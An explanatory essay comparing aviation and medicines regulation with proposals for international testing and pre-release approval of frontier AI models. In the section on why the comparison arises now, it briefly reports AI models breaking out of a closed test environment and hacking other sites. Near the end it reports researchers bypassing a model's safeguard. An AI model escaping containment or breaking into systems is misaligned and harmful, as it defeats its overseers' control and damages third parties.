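# Shared international infrastructure for building and testing AI, and the lessons of aviation and medicines regulation

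## How aircraft and medicines are regulated, and why AI policy looks to them

A company may not sell an airliner or a prescription medicine until a government agency has examined the evidence that it is safe. Both routinely cross borders, and no agency has the staff to examine every foreign product from scratch. Over the past century, governments have learned to use each other's work through common technical rules, agreements to accept foreign inspections, audits of regulators, and shared reports of accidents and side effects. Artificial intelligence has few such arrangements. A company can release a powerful AI model to most of the world in an afternoon, and whether any government has tested it first depends largely on what the company has agreed to. This is why ministers, researchers and some AI companies are interested in how aviation and medicines are regulated.

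### An aircraft, from the drawing board to a foreign airport

Suppose that Airbus designs a new airliner in Toulouse, and an American airline buys one and flies it to Singapore. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the first regulator involved, because the design is European. It must approve the company as a design organisation before it certifies the aeroplane. The company has to show that it has the procedures, competence and resources for the job, and EASA's *From idea to the sky* describes this approval as already an important part of the certification process.

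The design then goes through four stages, which begin, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, when the company presents a reasonably mature project. The safety and environmental rules in force on the date of application become the "certification basis", the list of requirements that the design has to meet. The company then proposes a programme for showing compliance with each requirement, including any special ones for features that the existing rules do not cover. Carrying out the programme takes years. Airbus, not EASA, bends the wings to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, fires birds at the windscreen and flies the prototypes. EASA's engineers read the results and attend some of the tests. If the evidence satisfies them, EASA closes the file and issues a type certificate, its finding that the design meets the safety requirements.

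The handbook *Airworthiness* explains that a type certificate covers only the design, and that operating an aircraft requires a separate airworthiness certificate. Because the buyer registers its aircraft in the United States, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues that certificate. The FAA must first validate the European type certificate by reviewing EASA's finding without repeating all the work behind it. How much it re-examines depends on the agreement between the two sides. The airline also needs an operating certificate, which the FAA grants only after checking such things as crew training and maintenance.

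When a foreign aircraft lands in Singapore, the authorities there do not certify it again. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts those minimum rules, called Standards and Recommended Practices, but does not certify aircraft itself. Singapore's inspectors may still board the aircraft to check its documents and condition.

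Checks continue for as long as an aircraft type is in service. Airlines and manufacturers report defects. If a fault affects the whole type, EASA orders an inspection or a repair, and the FAA normally issues a matching order for American aircraft. Either agency can ground the fleet.

### A medicine, from the laboratory to a foreign pharmacy

An American company with a compound that kills tuberculosis bacteria in a dish would next test it in cells and animals and send the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA doesn't object within thirty days, trials in people can start. The first trials involve a few dozen volunteers and are mainly used to find a safe dose. Trials in perhaps a few hundred patients then give a first idea of whether the drug works, and larger trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

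The company pays for all this and hospitals carry it out. The FDA can stop a trial, but it seldom runs one. Its doctors, chemists and statisticians come into their own at the end, when the company submits the full file: they go through the data, often reanalyse it, send inspectors to the factory and to some trial sites, and decide. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the typical passage through the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years, in the United States and in Europe alike. (Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and thinks the drug agencies will have to get faster.)

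To sell in Europe, the company sends much the same file to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee of experts from the national regulators gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. The file can be much the same because regulators and industry associations agree on what studies a drug needs and how to lay out the results. They do this through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which, like ICAO, does not approve products itself.

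Kenya's regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, could read the thousands of pages itself, but for certain medicines, including tuberculosis drugs, it can save time by using the World Health Organization's (WHO) work. Under WHO's "prequalification" programme, WHO assessors examine the file and inspect the factory. If the company consents, WHO shares its confidential reports with the Board, which still makes its own decision and aims to do so within about three months.

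Trials of a few thousand people will miss a reaction that affects one patient in fifty thousand, so safety monitoring continues after approval. Companies must report side effects to the FDA, doctors and pharmacists report them to national authorities, and WHO's monitoring programme pools reports from many countries in one database. A regulator can then add a warning to the label or take the drug off the market.

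### An industry's request and two poisonings

American aviation came under federal rules because the industry asked for them. FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* describes a boom in which many people feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots, and commercial operators pressed the government for safety standards. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates and investigate accidents. The FAA records that the Secretary also had to foster air commerce, so one department both promoted and regulated the industry. This is the regulator's own account, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies* also says that industry leaders believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial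 potential without federal action on safety. The FAA's first administrator took office in November 1958.

An American drug law of 1906 dealt mostly with labels. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold the result as an elixir. Over 100 people died, many of them children. Basic safety testing would have revealed the danger, but no law required it. The FDA seized the bottles on the legal ground that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and they contained none. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which the FDA reviews drugs before they reach the market.

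*We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* tells this history from an advocate's point of view. Emilia Javorsky, who wrote it, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Her other main case is thalidomide, which a German company began selling in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness. The drug was already on sale in dozens of countries when the American application reached Frances Kelsey in 1960, during her first month at the FDA. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and knew of reports of neurological side effects. The American licensee made dozens of visits to try to change her mind, but she refused to approve the drug. By 1961, reports of severe birth defects were arriving from Europe. Thalidomide harmed an estimated total of at least 10,000 children and also caused many stillbirths and miscarriages.

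Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Manufacturers now had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works, as well as prove it safe. They also had to report adverse effects, obtain the informed consent of trial subjects and follow good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines. Companies can and often do win approval by beating a placebo, so Javorsky overstates the law in saying that a new drug must be at least as good as the treatments already available. European governments also tightened their drug laws after thalidomide, and in 1965 the European Economic Community made authorisation before sale a common requirement.

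Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide complicates the case for regulators trusting one another more. If the FDA had followed the countries where thalidomide was already on sale, the drug would have gone on sale in the United States as well.

### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and reliance

Regulators have three main ways to save each other work, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same technical requirements. For example, members of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) have agreed that a company can test how long a tablet keeps by storing samples at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity. The company can then submit the same study to regulators in the United States, Japan and the European Union. Each regulator still reviews the results and makes its own decision, so two regulators can reach different conclusions from the same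 data.

Mutual recognition goes further. Countries agree to accept each other's test results, inspections or approvals as if they were their own. The United States and the European Union have such an agreement for inspections of medicine factories. If Irish inspectors have inspected a plant near Cork, the FDA does not normally send its own team, but it still decides for itself whether to approve the drug made there.

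Under reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's assessment but keeps the final decision. Kenya's use of WHO's reports is an example. The Board can still refuse approval after a favourable report, and nobody has to accept Kenya's assessments in return. A small regulator can therefore start relying on a larger one without negotiating a treaty.

Regulators can harmonise their rules with very little trust in how their counterparts abroad apply them. Mutual recognition requires regulators to trust each other's work, and that trust usually takes years of checking to build.

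### Who tests a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at a year behind the state of the art, so a model can stop being a frontier model simply because newer ones overtake it. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about a rash, and that other firms can build on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) gives the examples of search engines, office software and language-learning apps, which run on models that the firm behind the product may not have made.

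Developers do most of the testing of AI models. These structured tests, usually called evaluations, examine what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes to run evaluations, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026) and an institute in Singapore. The British and American institutes have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in that testing. Private evaluators do similar work. But outsiders generally need a contract with the developer to see anything non-public, and the terms are rarely disclosed. The developer also has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the evaluation and what is published.

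The aviation regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed must examine it, and regulators elsewhere start from that finding. No government has an equivalent duty to examine an AI model on behalf of the others. If a developer signs agreements with both the British and American institutes, they may each test the same model for the same hazard, such as its usefulness in a cyberattack, and neither has to accept the other's result. A developer that signs no agreement can release its model in either country without any government test. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and allowing the Commission to run its own evaluations, but it does not require anything like an aircraft's type certificate before a model is released. The institutes do compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,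 Evaluation and Science.

### Why the comparison comes up now

People have been proposing an "FDA for AI" for years, and in 2026 they had incidents to point to. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. On 17 September Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote on LinkedIn that AI may in time need a system like civil aviation's, The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* reported. Her argument was mainly about confidence. Thousands of standards cover how people build and service aircraft and run airports and airspace, and without them, she said, neither passengers nor crew would board and civil aviation would never have grown. She added that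 the safeguards for AI need more research and testing, which will take time. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation urged people to build the safety architecture before a catastrophe, rather than learn through accidents as aviation had. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton preferred the comparison with drugs. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, and that AI should have at least that much regulation. Amodei had already asked in June for rules modelled on the FAA's. American legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change once the Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January.

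The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI policy to learn from these sectors but acknowledges that AI has no perfect analogue. An airliner has one use and a drug has a few, but a frontier model is used in many sectors at once, which makes it hard to say what it should be safe for. AI also changes faster. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the analyst Alan Al-Qareh says a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a model goes out of date in six months. Governments also treat the best models as a matter of national security, which gives them a reason to keep foreign inspectors away. On 14 September, for example, Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China might overtake the United States.

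## Writing technical rules that many countries adopt

In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, the member states promise to collaborate in making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and they give ICAO the job of writing the standards. The convention's 96 articles contain almost no engineering detail, which is instead in nineteen annexes. ICAO counts more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures across the annexes and six volumes of operating procedures.

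The technical detail is in annexes rather than in the Convention itself, so ICAO can change it without ratification by member states. Amending the Convention requires two-thirds of the votes in the ICAO Assembly, where every member state has one vote, and then ratification by at least two-thirds of all member states.

### How ICAO adopts a standard

If investigators of several accidents find that pilots misread the same runway marking, their reports can start the process of writing a new international standard. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* lists accident investigations as one source of new work, alongside requests from states, regional bodies and industry. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission decides whether to take the problem on. Member states nominate the commission's nineteen members, but according to ICAO they act independently and do not represent the countries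 that nominated them.

The Commission usually gives a complicated subject to a panel of technical experts from governments and industry, who work on a draft until they agree. *Making SARPs*, a guide by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes the next stages. The Commission reviews the draft, mainly for controversial points, and sends it to every member state and to international organisations, which normally have three months to comment. ICAO's staff analyse the replies, and the Commission settles the text and passes it to the Council.

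The Council consists of 36 states, which the Assembly elects every three years. Under Article 90, an annex needs the votes of two-thirds of them, so 24 states can adopt a rule for all 193 members. Member states then have at least three months to object, and the rule takes effect unless a majority of them, currently 97, register their disapproval. Not responding therefore has the same effect as approving.

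ICAO says it takes about two years for a standard to go from first proposal to adoption. According to IFATCA's timetable, it usually takes another four months for the standard to formally take effect, and four more for states to prepare before it applies. IFATCA also says the whole review takes two years, from the Commission's first look to the day the standard applies, but that excludes the panel's drafting. By either estimate, a standard is likely to take well over two years from proposal to application, unless ICAO treats the matter as urgent.

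### What it costs to depart from a standard

A state can still decline to follow the rule. Under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule of its own, must notify ICAO of the difference but does not need permission. ICAO must then tell all the other members. The treaty gives states sixty days after the adoption of an amendment to send this notice. In IFATCA's more recent account, the deadline is a month before the standard applies.

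Runways show why governments want this freedom. ICAO's annex on aerodromes requires at least 90 metres of cleared ground beyond the strip around a longer runway, in case an aircraft overruns, and recommends 240 metres. An old airport between a town and the sea may not have room for 90. Its government can report the difference and keep the airport open, and foreign airlines can allow for the short overrun area. Falling short of the 240 metres is less serious, because ICAO only invites states to report departures from a recommended practice. Some differences arise because a country's own rule is stricter than ICAO's.

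The right to depart from a standard also makes the voting rule acceptable to governments. Few would let 24 others rewrite their domestic law, and if every standard bound every member, states would have good reason to block or weaken the demanding ones.

Departing from a standard has consequences, though, and they are greatest for aircraft. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, Article 39 requires its certificate to list every shortfall. Under Article 40, that aircraft cannot fly internationally without the permission of each state it enters. The same rules apply to a pilot whose licence falls short. A country can therefore approve a substandard aeroplane for domestic flights, but other states don't have to accept its certificate, as Article 33 would otherwise require. Over the high seas, states cannot depart from ICAO's rules of the air.

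Governments with larger markets can add their own penalty. In a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the political scientist Julia Morse points out that the United States and the European Union may restrict flights from countries that do badly in audits based on ICAO standards. Losing its routes to New York and Frankfurt would hurt a small state much more than ICAO's disapproval. The arrangement depends on governments admitting where they fall short, which is one reason ICAO audits them.

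### Drug regulators and drug companies at one table

Medicines have no equivalent of the Chicago Convention. By the late 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, America and Japan often had to repeat studies to suit each regulator. EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a course for patients on how drug regulation works, traces the ICH to officials' concern about the cost of these differences. The regulators of the three regions and the research-based drug industry founded the ICH together in April 1990.

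Companies were useful to the ICH because they knew which studies they were duplicating, and they stood to gain from doing fewer of them. In 2012 the ICH agreed to give regulators the final say, according to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). Today industry members can propose a subject, help to draft the guideline and argue over it, but only regulators vote on whether to adopt it.

The ICH chooses subjects once a year, and a working group of experts from regulators and companies then writes a draft. Step 1 ends when the experts agree on the draft. At Step 2 all the members, including companies, must reach consensus on the technical content, and the regulators alone then adopt it as a draft for consultation. At Step 3 each region consults on the draft. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, publishes it for comment. The working group then revises the text in response to comments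 from all the regions. The regulators adopt the final guideline at Step 4 and put it into effect in their own regions at Step 5.

Making changes after members have signed off is laborious. According to an internal FDA staff manual, a substantive change at that stage needs the agreement of all parties.

The ICH relies on the appeal of membership to get regulators to implement its guidelines, which are not treaty obligations. A regulator that wants to join should already have implemented three of them, on stability testing, making active ingredients and running clinical trials. After joining, it has to submit a plan for implementing five more within five years. By June 2021 the ICH had 18 members and 33 observers.

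Its best-known product, the Common Technical Document, was agreed in 2000 and divides an application to sell a medicine into five modules. The first contains forms and labels that differ by region. The other four are common to all regions and contain summaries, the chemistry and manufacture of the drug, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. Assessors in Tokyo and Washington can find data on a drug's shelf life under the same heading. Companies no longer have to rearrange thousands of pages for each agency.

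The format was easier to agree on because it leaves each regulator to make its own judgements, and that probably helps to explain why the document is still in use after 25 years.

The ICH finished nearly thirty guidelines in its first decade, but recent ones have taken a long time, judging by three examples. *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020) records that members chose to revise the guideline on good clinical practice in June 2019. The regulators adopted the new version in January 2025. RAPS's *ICH Updates* reported that a guideline on validating the laboratory methods that measure drug levels in trial samples had been under way since late 2016, and the regulators adopted it in May 2022. Each took about five and a half years. The ICH planned on three to four years for a guideline on the use of mathematical models in drug development,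 according to *ICH plans model-informed drug development guideline in 3-4 years* (Eglovitch, 2022).

### The AI rulebooks in late 2026

Most official guidance on AI comes from one government at a time. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists frameworks from the United States, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China, among others, and reports signs of fragmentation. The International Network has a non-binding best-practice document on evaluations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are the obvious sources of technical rules that organisations in many countries already use.

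The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, many of them private. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. To comply, an organisation has to adopt a written policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and likely effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify it. Related standards cover vocabulary, risk management and the competence of the auditors.

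ISO/IEC 42001 has to be very general to suit both a bank that has bought a chatbot and the developer of a frontier model. It does not list dangerous capabilities, prescribe evaluations for them or set a result at which a company should hold a model back. A certified company has shown that it has a system for managing risk, but its customers still have to find out how much risk it accepts.

The European Union asked for more specific standards to support its AI Act. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but states many of them broadly, for example by requiring an appropriate level of accuracy. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards giving the technical detail on ten subjects, including data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has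 approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

The standards missed their April 2025 deadline. That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let drafts skip a final round of voting if they had already won enough support, hoping to have the main standards ready by late 2026. Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties themselves, partly because companies had no finished standards to work from. Most of the duties had been due to apply in August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as machinery, August 2028.

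Even when complete, these standards will not cover how to test how useful a frontier model would be to someone building a biological weapon. The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately, and the working text for those models is a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. They began at the end of September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but little more than nine months after they started.

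The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act initially identifies by the computing power used to train them. A developer that signs this chapter must write down how it manages severe risks and evaluate its models for at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release.

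Developers keep considerable discretion under the code. They choose most of the evaluations and propose their own limits on acceptable risk, which the AI Office can question. Two companies could therefore sign the same chapter but test for the same hazard in different ways and set different limits. Signing is voluntary, although the legal duties behind the code are mandatory. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, since they must show in another way that they comply with those duties. A state that files a difference with ICAO faces similar but more serious consequences.

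The reports that developers send to the AI Office could one day become something like the Common Technical Document, but no agreement requires regulators outside the EU to accept them.

### Whether AI moves too fast for standards

The usual objection to international AI standards is that they will be out of date before anyone finishes them, and the pace of model releases gives some support to this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 4.1 in August, 4.5 in November and 4.6 the following February, or roughly one model every three months. At that rate, a company would release eight models in the two years that ICAO takes to adopt a standard, and about twenty-two in the time it took to revise the guideline on good clinical practice. Even the EU's code, which its drafters wrote in a hurry, took long enough for three releases at that pace.

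Whether a new model makes a rule obsolete depends largely on whether the rule sets a threshold or a process. Thresholds for AI have gone out of date quickly. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023, experts in the field answered 65% correctly and a system based on GPT-4 answered 39%. A regulator might reasonably have decided to examine any model that matched the experts more closely. By September 2024, OpenAI had reported that its o1 model beat people with doctorates on a subset of the questions. The regulator's threshold would have been reached within a year, and then by one leading model after another, so it would have been of very little use in identifying which of them were dangerous.

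The AI Act's own threshold has a similar weakness. The Act presumes that a model is in the strictest class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Very few models were thought to exceed that threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but dozens have since.

The margin by which an airliner's wings must exceed the greatest expected load has lasted since the 1930s, and the physics of a bending wing has not changed in that time. Nobody has an equally settled account of how an AI model's test score relates to the harm the model could do.

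Rules about process tend to hold up better. For example, testers could be required to record which version of a model they used, what tools it had, how many attempts it got and whether its safeguards were switched on. That requirement would have made sense for GPT-4 in 2023 and still makes sense now. The ICH's 1996 guideline on good clinical practice, which is largely about who must do what in a trial and what they must write down, went twenty years without an amendment. Process rules for AI would probably need revising sooner. Testing instructions written in 2023 for question-and-answer chatbots could easily have left out systems that work for hours on their own with access to a computer.

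A developer could follow process rules exactly, document an alarming result and release the model anyway, so somebody also has to decide which results are unacceptable. The practical answer is to let a small body change the figures quickly. ICAO does something similar with its operating procedures, which the Air Navigation Commission can approve without a vote of the Council. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold without a new law.

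Morse sees the same advantage in financial regulation. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on rules for banks, sets its standards without a treaty and was able to revise them within a few years of the 2008 crash. China revised its AI Safety Governance Framework even faster, publishing the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later, but it didn't need other countries to agree. Morse warns that informal standards often work best among small groups of like-minded states, which then have to work harder to persuade the rest of the world to adopt them.

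A process rule can also go out of date if it is too detailed. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, give the example of INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive meant to make environmental data from different member states work together. Its specifications assumed fixed datasets, such as maps, so when networks of continuously reporting sensors came into use, the Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air-quality monitoring systems. The prescribed file format was also poorly suited to machine learning, and the requirements for describing each dataset discouraged private companies from taking part.

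They give NanoDefine, a European project on how to determine whether a material counts as a nanomaterial, as a more successful example. Its designers expected both the measuring methods and the legal definition to change, so they built a software tool that could be updated with new versions of each. When the European Commission revised its definition, the tool could accommodate the change.

Faveri and colleagues are writing an opinion piece, with cases chosen to support their argument, and an awkward data format is a much smaller problem than an unsafe aircraft or drug. But the same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a rule named one benchmark and one reporting template, developers might still be filling in the template long after the benchmark had stopped distinguishing between models. If the rule instead required developers to explain why they chose a test and to report the conditions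 under which they ran it, they could switch to a better test when one became available. Regulators would then need people able to judge the explanations.

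## Approval before release

Makers of aircraft and medicines have to show that a product meets the requirements, and they cannot sell it until the regulator agrees. A drug with inconclusive trial results stays off the market even though nobody has shown that it does harm. By contrast, an American firm can sell a new kettle without approval, and if the kettle turns out to be dangerous, the government has to make the case for taking it off the market.

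Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. They define it as a regulator requiring a firm to run tests before a further step, such as selling a product, and using the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator's standard is usually higher than the firm's, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely than it otherwise would. Drug companies have a further reason to comply, because they earn most from their newest products and so always have another application on the way.

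### How long approval takes

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. Flight tests lasted twenty months, and the FAA counted 200,000 hours of work by its own experts. The process took longer than usual because Boeing had trouble building the aircraft. FAA rules normally allow five years for an airliner, and a manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer safety requirements. The cost of certification is hard to separate from the cost of design, since any sensible manufacturer would test the wings' strength and fly prototypes anyway.

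Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen studied 106 drugs from ten companies and estimated in 2016 that developing an approved drug cost an average of $2.6 billion. About $1.4 billion of that was money spent, including on drugs that failed, and the rest was the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public data on a different set of drugs and estimated a median of about $1 billion. The average drug in the 2016 study took eight years to get from its first human trial to approval.

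The regulator's review is short and cheap by comparison. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about a year of receiving it, and charges the company more than $4 million. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main costs of this kind of regulation come from the experiments, not from the agency's decision.

Regulators also need a rule for what happens when they miss a deadline. If the FDA doesn't respond in time, a company can begin human trials but cannot sell the drug. Under the 1938 law, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after sixty days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty days. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

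### Letting the manufacturer sign for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Federal law lets it appoint private individuals to make findings on its behalf, and its Organization Designation Authorization programme extends this power to whole companies. An engineer in Boeing's authorised unit might review a colleague's stress calculations for a bracket and sign that they meet the relevant rule, and that signature counts as the FAA's. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and supervises the unit. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification activities.

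Regulators delegate because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and because it frees the agency's own specialists to work on whatever is new. The weakness is that the person signing for the government is paid by the applicant. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Europe delegates similarly: an approved design organisation declares that its product complies, and EASA decides how closely to check based on how novel the feature is and how bad a mistake would be.

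An AI regulator would be short of specialists too. It could let a developer's staff sign off on routine findings, such as whether a model still refuses a list of known dangerous requests, and send government testers to examine new capabilities. But someone would first have to sort the routine findings from the unusual ones, which the FAA could do after decades of certifying aeroplanes.

### Changing a product after approval

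Boeing has added every later version of the 737 to a certificate that the FAA issued in 1967. A manufacturer that changes a certified design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA examines the change and whatever it affects. A significant change generally has to meet current safety rules, and a change so extensive that it amounts to a new aircraft needs a new certificate.

European medicines law sorts changes, which it calls variations, by risk. A company that changes its address can tell the regulator afterwards. To lengthen a product's shelf life, it normally notifies the regulator first and may go ahead if it hears no objection within thirty days. Adding a new disease to the licence requires a full assessment, which usually takes two or three months, plus the time the company spends answering questions.

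These procedures are awkward for software that its maker expects to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress therefore authorised the FDA to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. For example, a company that sells an AI program for flagging strokes on brain scans may expect to retrain it on images from new scanners. In its application, the company describes those changes, explains how it will test each one and what result the program must reach, and assesses what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release updates that stay within it without further approval, but it must make a new submission if it wants the program to find tumours as well.

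This is probably the most useful part of either regime for AI, because developers keep changing models after release. They adjust safeguards, connect new tools and let the model work for longer on a task. A regulator could approve a range of such updates in advance, provided the developer repeats certain tests each time and the model stays below an agreed score. It is fairly easy to tell when an update to the stroke program has gone too far, though, because the program has a stated purpose. The plan for a general-purpose model, which has no such purpose, would need limits on capability, and these limits go out of date quickly.

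### The proposals of Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton

Dario Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is based on the FAA. The framework that his company, Anthropic, published with his essay covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (the same figure as in the EU's AI Act), by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. In the essay, Amodei says that a qualified third party should have to test each model, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that presents unacceptable risks, and the framework would enforce this with fines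 tied to worldwide revenue.

The framework is looser than the FAA's system in two ways. First, an independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's own evaluations and risk reports, but doesn't have to run new tests on the model. Second, the developer can apparently go ahead unless the government finds a risk unacceptable, so part of the burden of proof stays with the government.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they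 license. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

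Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He adds that a company that follows them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts to get round safeguards, and it would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Scores on a set of benchmarks, rather than computing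 power, would determine which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States, wherever it was developed.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so, TechCentral reported. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, was more critical. He said that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that comparable bodies in finance had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

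Geoffrey Hinton has said that an AI company should have to convince a regulator, as a drug company does, but his remark includes no mechanism for this. Taken literally, it is the strictest of these proposals, because a model with inconclusive safety evidence would never be released.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | If the review is not finished | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
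| FAA-style framework, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | The government can block | Release apparently goes ahead unless the government blocks it | Power to block covers deployment; internal use not singled out |
| Industry-funded body, July 2026 | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer at first, later the body | Developer may release at first; later the model must pass | Not covered by the review |
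| Five principles, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed organisations | The government | Models above a threshold wait until safety catches up | Risk assessment first, and a possible wait before building successors |
| Hinton's comparison with drugs | The developer, as with drugs | A regulator | The developer waits | Not specified |

Hassabis does not say what happens if the testers need more than 30 days. While the scheme is voluntary, the developer can release the model anyway. Once the scheme became compulsory, Congress would have to choose between the FDA's rule before 1962, which let a company sell a drug if the agency did not object in time, and its rule since, which requires the agency's approval first.

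### What the US government has done

In early June, Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for voluntary access to their models but does not require approval, as 杨 reported in *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*. Within weeks, the administration was holding models back anyway. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. According to TechCentral, he acted after Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to switch both models off worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules or protocol. OpenAI then delayed its GPT-5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request.

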